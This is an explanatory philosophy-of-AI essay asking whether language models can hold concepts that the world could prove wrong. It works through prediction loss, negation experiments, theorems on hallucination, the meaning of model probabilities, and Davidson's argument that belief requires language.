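# Whether a Language Model Can Have Concepts That Reality Could Prove Wrong

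## What a language model computes and what it takes for a concept to be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question or half a page of code, and produces a plausible continuation one small piece at a time. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree over whether the models have concepts at all, and in particular over whether a model could have a concept that the world might show to be mistaken, in the way that someone who thinks whales are fish is mistaken about whales. Sceptics hold that a model has only a probability distribution over text, and so has nothing stable enough for the world to refute. Some of their opponents reply that word statistics capture the structure of human concepts. Others argue that some internal states of trained models can misrepresent things.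 The sceptical claim has no standard formulation, and the people who dispute it often mean different things by "concept", "wrong" and even "model".

### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software turns each input token into a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where a mechanism called attention brings information from the numbers for "class" into the numbers for "it".

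A language model's activations are the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text, and they change with every input. Its weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's activations are turned into the next layer's. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use.

At the end of the stack the network produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

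$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $e$ is the constant 2.718..., and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next, given the text so far.

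Suppose the text so far is "A whale is a kind of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Possible next token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| fish | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| bird | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The last column gives the prediction loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

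$$L = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

The loss is zero if the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The average loss over a very large body of text is the next-token cross-entropy, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes as the standard objective.

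The loss compares the model's distribution over next tokens with the token that comes next in the training text. If a passage from an old sermon continues with "fish", training shifts the weights to make "fish" more likely after similar words. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in each context. A network whose activations distinguish sermons from zoology textbooks can therefore lower its loss by predicting differently in the two. As Lin puts it, the model learns a conditional distribution, not a single average answer.

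To produce text, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The rule for picking is separate from the network. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "mammal". Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would print "fish" about one time in four. Engineers can also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "mammal" rises to about 0.87. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user sees. A single "fish" in the output is weak evidence of what the model would print most of the time.

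### Pretraining and post-training

The training described so far is called pretraining, and its corpus often holds trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call highly capable "but hardly useful". A base model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on prompts paired with good responses, then on signals about which of several responses people prefer. They may also reward outputs that pass a check, such as correct answers to mathematical problems. Lin argues that instruction and preference training update the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is not an untouched core with a filter added, as many users imagine. Products can also have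 external filters, but those are separate software. After post-training, the next-token distribution reflects the example responses, the raters' preferences and the checks, as well as the patterns of text in the corpus.

We cannot work out everything a language model does from its training objective alone. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "the model was trained to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason". They say the inference overlooks post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. They still think that the training data and objective plausibly constrain what a model can learn and represent, and that mathematical results about the architecture prove limits on what it can compute. They recommend examining the trained network as well.

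### What a concept is

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. One widespread view is that concepts are representations in the mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, her beliefs have parts, such as one for Dave and one for *taller*, and those parts are her concepts. Supporters argue that recombinable parts explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and how a physical process in a brain can also be reasoning.

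On the rival view, a concept is an ability. Having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett, who held a view of this sort, objected that an inner item, such as an image or a word that comes to mind, explains nothing by itself. He argued that we would still have to explain what makes it stand for cats, and that adding another inner item would only raise the same question again. Defenders of inner items answer that the ability is what needs explaining, and that the best explanation will probably mention representations.

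Long before language models, Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can make sense to say a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even if nobody reading its code would find a representation with that content. Anyone who accepts this description is already willing to attribute a thought to a machine based on how it plays.

Another tradition treats concepts as abstract objects, the meanings of words. On this view, a person or a machine has a concept if it "grasps" the meaning, and philosophers then have to explain what grasping a meaning is.

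A definition of "concept" that does not choose among these helps with the question about language models. Here, a concept is what lets a thinker treat different things as the same kind or the same individual, and apply that classification rightly or wrongly. An inner item or an ability could do this.

A concept also differs from the information that goes with it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests using a separate word, "conceptions", for the facts, typical examples, images and theories that a thinker uses to sort things and reason about them. Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep them as pets call up different information, but both can be using the same concept of a bird. A mistake in the information doesn't necessarily change what someone is thinking about. A patient who thinks that arthritis, a disease of the joints, occurs in muscles is still thinking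 about arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct the mistake.

### A person who calls whales fish

Suppose a boy named Tom sees a whale in a film on Monday and calls it a fish. On Thursday he calls the trout on his plate a fish. On Saturday he stands under a whale skeleton in a museum and says it must have been an enormous fish. A guide explains that whales are mammals, which breathe air and suckle their young. Tom stops calling whales fish.

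The guide could have corrected Tom only if he had the same concept of a fish on all three days, whatever else he was thinking about in the cinema or at dinner. This is *stability*, which means that the same concept is used across wordings, tasks and occasions. Tom also applied the concept to something it does not cover. This is *misrepresentation*, in which a state represents something as other than it is. Lastly, he changed his mind because of what whales are like. This is *revision*, a change in a concept or belief because the world turned out to conflict with it. If Tom had stopped using the word only because his friends laughed at him, the change would not have been a revision.

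These three parts are a working division for the question about language models, not a standard taxonomy. The division is useful because one part can be present without the others. For example, if the guide had been away, Tom would have kept his stable concept of whales and gone on misrepresenting them for the rest of his life.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke wrote that when a biologist denies that whales are fish, we need not suppose that the biologist's concept of a fish differs from the layman's: "he simply corrects the layman". Neither "whales are fish" nor "whales are mammals" was supposed to be true by definition, so people could discover which was true. On this reading, Tom kept his concept and revised a belief.

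The history is more complicated than the example. In 1818 James Maurice, an inspector of fish oil, claimed fees for inspecting barrels of whale oil, and the defence replied that whales are not fish. The jury sided with Maurice. In *On Whales and Fish. Two models of interpretation*, Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña note that the jury relied on a use of "fish" that was well established at the time and included whales. They think the verdict could plausibly be considered either correct or incorrect. John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, departs further from Kripke and holds that changes in culture and language did more than scientific discovery to separate whales from fish.

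If a speaker in 1818 used "fish" for anything that lives in the sea and swims, then calling a whale a fish was not a mistake, and a biologist who objected was using a different concept. Whether someone has misrepresented something therefore depends on which concept they were using, and this is hard to show if their concept shifts from one sentence to the next. An observer may also be unable to tell a correction from a change in what the speaker means by "fish".

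Philosophers disagree about whether concepts need all three. They commonly require that a concept can be applied incorrectly, by some standard other than what seems right to whoever applies it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe two accounts of where that standard comes from. In the first, it is enough that other people can assess the application as right or wrong. In the second, an internal state must have the function of representing something, so that it is in error when it responds to something else. As they describe them, neither account requires the thinker to correct itself.

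Research on animals has produced a more demanding test. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) the philosopher Colin Allen proposed looking for evidence that an animal monitors its own errors. As Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, sets it out, an organism may reasonably be credited with a concept of a tree, say, when it does the following:

- it systematically tells some trees from some things that are not trees;
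- it can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so;
- it can learn to do better as a result of detecting them.

That is close to a demand for revision, and it does not mention language. But Allen offered the conditions as good grounds for attributing a concept, and said they need not be necessary or sufficient for having one. He compared them to blood on a suspect's socks, which may be a good reason to believe the suspect is a murderer but is not part of what murder is. Parellada doubts that the distinction between good grounds and sufficient conditions is as sharp as Allen made it.

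Donald Davidson required much more for having a concept. He argued that an animal does not have the concept of a cat merely because it can pick cats out from their surroundings, so getting better at picking them out would not be enough either. The animal also needs many other beliefs about cats, trees and the like, and above all the idea that a belief may be false. Davidson gave the example of a person who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. The person sees that his earlier belief did not match the facts, and so he has the idea of a reality that does not depend on what he believes. Davidson thought that this idea requires language.

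So a finding that a language model meets one of these requirements would settle the matter for some philosophers and leave others unmoved. (Many theorists add a requirement outside the trio, that a thinker must be able to recombine its concepts freely into new thoughts.)

### Which part of the system would have the concept

It is obvious who had the concept in Tom's case, but with a language model there are at least three candidates for what has the concept, and evidence that one of them has it may not be evidence that another does.

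The output distribution is the candidate sceptics usually have in mind. In the three-token example it gives 0.67 to "mammal" and 0.24 to "fish", but these probabilities apply to only one point in one text. A concept would have to be found in the pattern of the model's predictions across many contexts, such as a zoology exam question about whales, a retelling of the story of Jonah, and a text in Spanish. This fits the view of concepts as abilities fairly well, since an ability also shows itself over many occasions.

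The trained network's internal states are another candidate, and someone who thinks concepts are inner items will look for them there. Researchers search the activations for features, which are directions that respond to a particular thing, property or topic. Beckmann and Queloz cite a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under various descriptions, in several languages and in pictures.

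An old thought experiment shows how the verdicts can differ. Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible exchanges. Suppose a Blockhead's table reproduces a language model's output exactly. If having a concept depends only on what a system can do, then either both machines have a given concept or neither does. But their internal workings have almost nothing in common, so a philosopher who identifies concepts with inner items could say that the network has concepts and the table does not. (Real language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner note that they memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that their training corpus does not contain.) Activations can also carry information that plays no part in producing the output, and anyone who studied only the output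 distribution would miss it.

The third candidate is the deployed system, which is what most people use. It includes the network, the instructions the company places before the user's words, and any search engines, databases, calculators and stored notes the company has connected. Lin distinguishes three places where such a system keeps information: the weights, the text the model is currently processing, and external storage from which the software copies material into that text.

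A system's accuracy can change a great deal while its network stays the same. Lin reports that adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark of factual questions called FreshQA by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent relative to the same model without them. Lin also cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The FreshQA comparison better isolates the effect of the added information because it holds the model constant.

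The surrounding software can also remove a model's answers. In the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, filters on the company's servers interrupted or overwrote responses about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Post-training had already built part of the censorship into the weights, and outside groups later reduced it by training the model further. When an answer is missing from the app, a user can't tell from the app alone whether the network didn't produce it or the filters removed it.

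The choice of candidate matters most for revision. Suppose an assistant calls a whale a fish, the user says that whales are mammals, and the product saves a note of the correction. A week later, the software copies the note into the prompt, and the assistant answers "mammal". The weights have not changed, but the stored notes have, and including the note in the prompt changes the next-token distribution. Whether anything has revised its view of whales depends on whether "the assistant" means the network alone or the network together with its notes.

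## The argument that a probability distribution over text has nothing for reality to refute

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins wrote that people take a risk whenever they apply their concepts to things, because the world has properties of its own and "can well defy the concepts that are indexed to it". Someone who calls a whale a fish takes that risk. Alvarado (2024) quotes Sahlins in *What Large Language Models Know*, an essay on why language models produce false statements. Alvarado argues that the models inherit a theory of meaning that leaves out what words refer to, so even their true sentences are true by accident.

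A sceptic has to show that a language model has nothing that could be mistaken. Pointing at its mistakes does not show this, because people make mistakes too. The best argument for it has three steps. First, training rewards a model for agreeing with its corpus, whether or not the corpus agrees with the world. Second, a probability distribution only ranks things, without ruling any out as a concept does. Third, nothing in the model corresponds to a proposition, the true or false claim that a sentence expresses.

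### What the prediction loss rewards

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", 70 per cent of the texts in a corpus continue with "Canberra", the correct answer, and 30 per cent with "Sydney". One model matches the corpus and gives the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A second model gives 0.99 to Canberra and 0.01 to Sydney, which is much closer to what a well-informed person would think.

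The expected loss is the average of the losses for the two continuations, weighted by how often each occurs. For the model that matches the corpus it is

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

and for the model that is nearly certain of Canberra it is

$$-0.7\ln 0.99 - 0.3\ln 0.01 \approx 1.39$$

(Losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.) The better-informed model has more than twice the loss, and nearly all of that loss comes from the texts that name Sydney. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest expected loss, so training pushes the second model towards the first.

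Suppose Australia moved its capital to Sydney but the corpus stayed the same. Both losses would also stay the same, because the calculation does not include the capital's location. That location can affect the model only by changing what people write.

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, cites research finding that large corpora from before 2020 contained far more statements calling Pluto the ninth planet than calling it a dwarf planet. The myth that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains also appears more often than its correction. Mácha concludes that producing the statistically best continuation is a different goal from producing the true one, and that a model trained to do the first will do the second only as an unreliable by-product.

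### Ranking and ruling out

A whale cannot be both a mammal and a fish, so Tom had to give up one classification when the guide corrected him. A next-token distribution that gives 0.67 to "mammal" and 0.24 to "fish" contains no such conflict, because it already gives some probability to whatever whales turn out to be.

A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance also gives some probability to no rain, but a few months of records can still show that the forecasts are bad. Giving some probability to every outcome is therefore not enough to make a distribution impossible to refute. The forecaster's probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other, and in that sense the two outcomes still exclude each other.

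In 2024 two researchers in France argued that a language model's probabilities lack this structure. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, start from the rule that for any claim $\phi$ and its denial $\neg\phi$, a probability distribution $P$ over propositions satisfies

$$P(\phi) + P(\neg\phi) = 1$$

A language model's distribution, which they call $\mu$, covers strings of words. The claim and its denial are two strings among an enormous number, and all of them share a total probability of 1. If any other string gets some of it, then

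$$\mu(\phi) + \mu(\neg\phi) < 1$$

The second part of Asher and Bhar's proof concerns logical truths such as "It is not the case that whales both are and are not fish", each of which should have a probability of 1. There are infinitely many of these truths, but a distribution over individual strings can give a probability of 1 to at most one string. Asher and Bhar call a significant departure from every logically possible probability assignment "strong hallucination", and they conclude that any model that picks its output from a distribution over strings must strongly hallucinate.

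The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on treating the probability that a model produces a sentence as its degree of belief in what the sentence expresses. A person who is certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia rarely says so. The probability that she says it and the probability that she denies it add up to almost zero, yet her beliefs are coherent. So the proof shows that probabilities of strings are not degrees of belief. A sceptic can use that result only if the model has nothing else that could serve as a degree of belief.

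Asher and Bhar's remedy was to handle negation outside the ordinary computation, using a separate procedure that sets the probability of a claim's denial to one minus the probability of the claim. They tested it on models that are now old, such as Llama 3 8B. How well today's models handle negation without this procedure is an empirical question.

### How recent models handle "not"

Language models often answer negated questions incorrectly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions came from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was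 about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

When the answers did change, they nearly always stayed in the right category. A model that avoided "Madrid" named another city rather than an unrelated word. But the open models examined repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. We would expect the opposite from a thinker who uses a fact to rule something out, since the surer you are that Madrid is the capital, the easier it should be to avoid naming it.

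Language models sometimes answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the team's work on the activations of open models points to a cause other than mistaking the odd question for a typing error. The word "not" shifted the activations at the end of the prompt in much the same direction from one question to the next. Subtracting that direction in one model, Gemma 3 12B, restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. The shift weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the weakening is too slight, the model still answers "Madrid". Repetition was also especially common when the favoured alternative was itself the answer to avoid, as "Paris" would be in a question about France. This is close to what the sceptic describes, because the network makes "Madrid" less likely without ruling it out.

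Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found something more like exclusion. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores they gave to a right and a wrong next word. The models preferred the right word in 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts, against 92 to 97 per cent of the ordinary ones. Yet adding "not" shifted the relative scores toward the word that the negation made correct at least 95 per cent of the time.

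The team traced many of the failures to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur near the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling that attention from the best-performing layer onwards raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. In that model and one other, the team also found that the middle layers process negation mostly by building a representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" favours "solid", and less by suppressing "gas".

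The two teams' different prompts may explain some of the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves a handful of alternatives that a network can represent together, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues' result is also a reason not to infer too much from wrong answers. Millière and Buckner borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence, and point out that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A network that processes "not" correctly and then overrides the result has a different defect from one that ignores the word.

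Researchers can also ask a model to state how probable a claim is, instead of using its next-token distribution. These stated probabilities can be much more coherent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes earlier evidence that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to almost exactly 1. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a harder test on seven leading models. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having flu, an 80 per cent chance of fever with flu and a 20 per cent chance of fever without it, the doctor must put the overall chance of fever at 50 per cent. Coherence with this rule varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence, and a model that was persistently incoherent on an item was more likely to be wrong about it.

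Coherent numbers are not enough for exclusion either. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) measures how badly a model endorses both a claim and its denial by the amount by which the two probabilities exceed 1:

$$v = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\phi) + p(\neg\phi) - 1\bigr)$$

A model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial has a violation of 0.2, because the two add up to 1.2. A model that gives 0.1 to each has no violation, because it assigns so little probability to either. *Beyond Calibration* describes a useless system that passes even a strict test of whether probabilities add up correctly. Given three possible labels, the system assigns each label a probability of one third and each denial two thirds, whatever the item is.

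The experiments suggest that recent models can treat a claim and its denial as exclusive, but that they do so unreliably and the result depends heavily on how one asks. The sceptic therefore cannot say that the models have no way of doing this.

### Nothing that corresponds to a proposition

The sceptic may reply that these are symptoms of a deeper lack. In a conversation with Richard Dawkins in June 2025, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker said that neural networks generalise by similarity and blend things that tend to go together, which makes their output plausible but not always factual. He said this happens because "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the proposition that the capital of France is Paris.

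Mácha starts from this remark and separates two problems it could refer to. The *truth source problem* is that nothing a model receives reliably marks which claims are true. Its corpus, its users and its search results can all be wrong. The *truth representation problem* is that the model could not record the truth of a claim even if someone supplied it, because it represents meaning at the level of tokens, and single words are neither true nor false. Either problem could exist without the other. A corpus of only true sentences would solve the first problem but not the second, and a model could still recombine words from those sentences into false ones.

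On the second problem, Mácha argues that a system has to represent truth to produce only true claims, and that to represent truth it has to represent propositions, the things that are true or false. Current models, he says, have no data structure that pairs a proposition with a truth value. As evidence, he cites experiments in which researchers edited facts inside trained models. In one, they corrected a model that had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it would answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model stored each fact separately, a correction about Namibia should not affect its answers about Russia.

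This is good evidence that a model's facts share storage. It is weaker evidence that the model has no propositions, and Mácha does not consistently claim that it has none. Late in the paper he allows that models do represent atomic propositions, the basic claims whose truth does not depend on one another, but says that each representation is spread over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers). His objection is that no proposition has a vector of its own. That objection concerns how propositions are stored, and Pinker's "nothing" is a much stronger claim. If shared storage ruled out propositions, people would need a separate group of neurons for every belief, and it is doubtful that brains are organised that way.

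The experiments bear more directly on reliability. If learning the capital of Namibia always made a thinker less sure of the capital of Russia, that thinker would be hard to correct, even if both beliefs were real. Whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones is an empirical question and part of Mácha's dispute with the philosopher David Chalmers.

### A theorem about factual models

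There is also a mathematical argument for the sceptic's conclusion. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (EMNLP 2023), Bouyamourn proves that neural language models are not "factual". He defines a model as factual if every sentence it produces describes an actual state of the world.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- every sentence is unambiguous and describes exactly one state of the world;
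- the software outputs whichever sentence the model makes most probable, given the corpus and the prompt;
- training never observes which states of the world obtain, so the learned model is the same whichever do.

Write $C$ for the corpus, $P$ for the prompt (no longer a probability), $\hat f$ for the learned model and $\hat y$ for its output. $R(\hat y)$ is the state of the world that the output describes, and $V_0$ assigns 1 to states that actually obtain and 0 to the rest. The theorem is that being the most probable sentence does not imply being true:

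$$\hat y = \arg\max_x \hat f(x \mid C, P) \;\;\not\Rightarrow\;\; V_0[R(\hat y)] = 1$$

Suppose a model outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and consider two possible worlds, one where the sentence is true and one where it is false. By the third assumption, the model is the same in both worlds, so it outputs the same sentence in both. Nothing it has learned rules out that the actual world is the one where the sentence is false.

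A second theorem extends this to a corpus that contains only true sentences. If the model produces a sentence that does not restate anything in the corpus, there can be two worlds in which every sentence in the corpus is true, but the new sentence is true in only one of them. A corpus of true sentences therefore does not guarantee true output, which supports Mácha's point that the truth source is not the only problem.

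The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, which holds the corpus fixed while the world varies. In practice the two vary together. If Australia had put its capital in Sydney, its atlases, news reports and school essays would have been different, and so would a model trained on them. The theorem is about what is guaranteed, and Bouyamourn writes that it shows only that hallucination is always possible, not that models always hallucinate.

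The same reasoning applies to a historian who works only from documents. Any finite set of documents could be exactly as it is and her conclusion could still be false. We would not infer that she has no concepts, or that her conclusions are not about the past. The theorem shows that a model is fallible in the same way as anyone who depends on testimony.

The theorem also fits poorly with the claim that reality has nothing to refute. The map $R$ assigns a state of the world to every sentence the model produces. If the model outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the sentence is false because the Australian parliament is in Canberra. A sceptic can answer that English speakers gave the sentence its meaning, so it can be false even if the model has no concepts, just as a misprint in an atlas can be false although the printing press has none. That is a fair answer, but the theorem doesn't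 support it, because it starts from sentences that already have truth conditions and doesn't explain where a model's own states would get theirs.

Bouyamourn's proposed fix filters the output. The system generates candidate sentences, compares each with a set of verified claims, and prints only the sentences that paraphrase one of those claims. If none do, it prints "I don't know". Like the search tools and filters around commercial models, this can make the deployed system more truthful without changing the network.

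### Text, events and answers

The Canberra calculation, the proof about negation and the theorem all assume it is clear what a model's probabilities are probabilities of. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that researchers routinely fail to distinguish whether a model is estimating how likely a piece of text is, estimating how likely an event is, or giving the best answer to a question.

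The main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads in 75 per cent of cases. A model that estimates text should give "heads" a probability of 0.75, and a model that estimates the event should give it 0.6. A model that has to predict the next toss should give it 1, because answering "heads" every time is right more often than any other policy, even though the coin often lands tails.

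| Task | Coin | Capital of Australia | Training that aims at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating text | 0.75 for heads | 0.7 for Canberra | Pretraining |
| Estimating events | 0.6 for heads | Close to 1 for Canberra | Instruction training, if it teaches the model to state probabilities |
| Giving an answer | Heads every time | Canberra every time | Instruction and preference training |

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The text would match events only if the corpus consisted of faithful reports, and it does not. Wagner and Abend mention an experiment in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

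Post-training mostly changes the third. Instruction training keeps the same loss but applies it to prompts paired with good responses, so the model estimates what someone trying to answer well would write. Preference training replaces the loss with a reward to maximise. Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-reward response, so developers add a penalty to keep the model from moving too far from what it was before preference training.

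This reverses the result of the Canberra calculation. Suppose raters give 1 point for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The model that matches the corpus then averages 0.70 points, and the nearly certain one averages 0.99. Leaving the penalty aside, preference training favours the nearly certain model, even though its prediction loss is higher. The first step of the sceptic's argument therefore holds for base models but not for the assistants that people use.

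The distinction also weakens the argument from exclusion. In one of Wagner and Abend's examples, someone asks for a person's date of birth. A model that is unsure should still give its best guess every time, and it can add "but I'm not sure" to convey its doubt. The probability of generating the date would then be close to 1, while the model's estimate that the date is correct might be much lower. If that is right, we can't read a model's commitments directly from its next-token probabilities, and a model that assigns probability to both a claim and its denial may still accept one of them.

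None of this makes post-trained models good at estimating how likely events are. Wagner and Abend think asking the model for an explicit probability is the only common method whose aim matches that task. They warn that the method depends on the quality of the model and is subject to biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the options.

### What a training objective leaves open

A sceptic could narrow the claim to base models and say that these, at least, have only a distribution over text. This commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it infers what a trained system lacks from a description of its training objective. The loss contains no term for the location of the capital, but the trained network could still contain something that tracks it.

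Grammar is a well-studied comparison. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The prediction loss has no term for nouns or grammatical number. Yet researchers have found information about number in the activations of trained models, and when they erased it, the models became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Training produced an internal state that tracks number because tracking it improves prediction. In another experiment, models trained only on sentences with subjects next to their verbs still matched the two when other words came between them, which is hard to explain as memorization of particular sentences.

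Grammatical number is a property of text, however, and Millière and Buckner leave open whether predicting tokens can also produce states that represent things outside language, such as whales or cities. Exposing the fallacy removes a reason to deny that models have anything that could be wrong, but it gives no reason to think they do.

There is a more specific reason to think that prediction pushes a model towards the facts. The calculation with 70 and 30 per cent lumped all the texts together. Suppose instead that half of them are careful, such as atlases and government pages, and name Canberra 98 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and name it 42 per cent of the time. The overall share is still 70 per cent. As with the sermons and the zoology textbooks, a network that can tell the two kinds apart has a lower loss:

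| Probability given to Canberra | Loss on careful texts | Loss on careless texts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 in both | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 in careful texts, 0.42 in careless ones | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

A network that can tell careful contexts from careless ones names Canberra with near certainty in the careful ones. Wagner and Abend explain when this brings the model close to the facts. They treat a text as the work of a writer with certain beliefs and aims, which the context partly reveals. If the context makes clear that the writer saw what happened and always reports it faithfully, an ideal model's probability for the report equals the probability of the event. Developers and users can make the model more likely to answer as such a writer would. Preference training does this in general, instruction training does it for questions, and a few examples of accurate answers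 in the prompt do it for that one text.

But suppose Canberra and Sydney were swapped in every text. The losses would be the same, and the network would name Sydney with near certainty in careful contexts. The loss rewards the network for predicting the text of atlases, whether or not the atlases are right. When the network names Canberra in careful contexts, it is right because geographers checked and it learned from text that reflects their work. Even careful writers listed Pluto as the ninth planet before astronomers reclassified it in 2006, so a model trained only on their texts from that time would have confidently called it a planet.

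This leaves the sceptic with a narrower claim, that during pretraining on a fixed corpus the world can correct a model only through what people have written. Where careful writers share an error, a model that predicts them well will repeat it. Post-training adds other ways to correct the model. Raters can reward a true answer that most of the corpus gets wrong, but a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". An automatic check on code depends less on opinion, since a program that crashes earns no reward however often people have recommended it.

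## Whether being wrong requires someone who answers to the world

If an atlas names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it contains an error, but we would say that whoever wrote or checked the page was mistaken, not the atlas. Some philosophers think the same is true of language models, regardless of what training rewards or what the activations contain. They could grant that a model has a stable internal state for whales and still deny that the model is ever wrong about whales. In their view, only a thinker can be wrong, and a thinker must have *answerability*, which means treating its own claims as things the world can show to be mistaken.

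Evidence about negation or about what the prediction loss rewards does not affect this argument, which depends on whether being wrong requires answerability. The best-known arguments that it does are from Donald Davidson, John Haugeland and Charles Sanders Peirce, who all wrote before large language models existed.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson set out his reasons in "Rational Animals", a 1982 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). It begins with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought that anyone watching could rightly say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

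Davidson asks which belief this would be. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, a person can still believe that the cat is in that oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight. These are two different beliefs, and it is hard to see why the dog would have one rather than the other. The dog also cannot think of the oak as a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. Davidson doubts that we could tell whether a dog has these beliefs.

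He admits that this shows only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". His main argument is more ambitious:

1. Anyone who has beliefs must be open to surprise, like the person in Davidson's example who finds no coin in his pocket.
2. Surprise takes more than a change of belief. The person has to notice the difference between what he believed and what he believes now, and so come to think that his earlier belief was false.
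3. So anyone who has beliefs must have the concept of a belief, which is the concept of a state that is true or false depending on how things are.
4. Only a creature that communicates in language can have that concept.
5. So only a creature with language can have beliefs.

Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that the concept of objective truth comes only through language, so he offered an analogy. A man bolted to the ground can tell what direction an object is in, but often not how far away it is. If he can move, he can take a second bearing and triangulate to find the distance. Davidson thought that two creatures get the idea of how an object really is in a similar way, when they both respond to it and talk to each other.

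Davidson's claim that believers must be open to surprise is also weaker than it looks. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket might change his mind, but a creature might also have many beliefs and replace the false ones without ever noticing. Davidson says this is impossible but gives little argument. Someone who thinks the dog drops its belief about the oak when it spots the cat in the maple can accept his whole account of surprise and still reject his conclusion.

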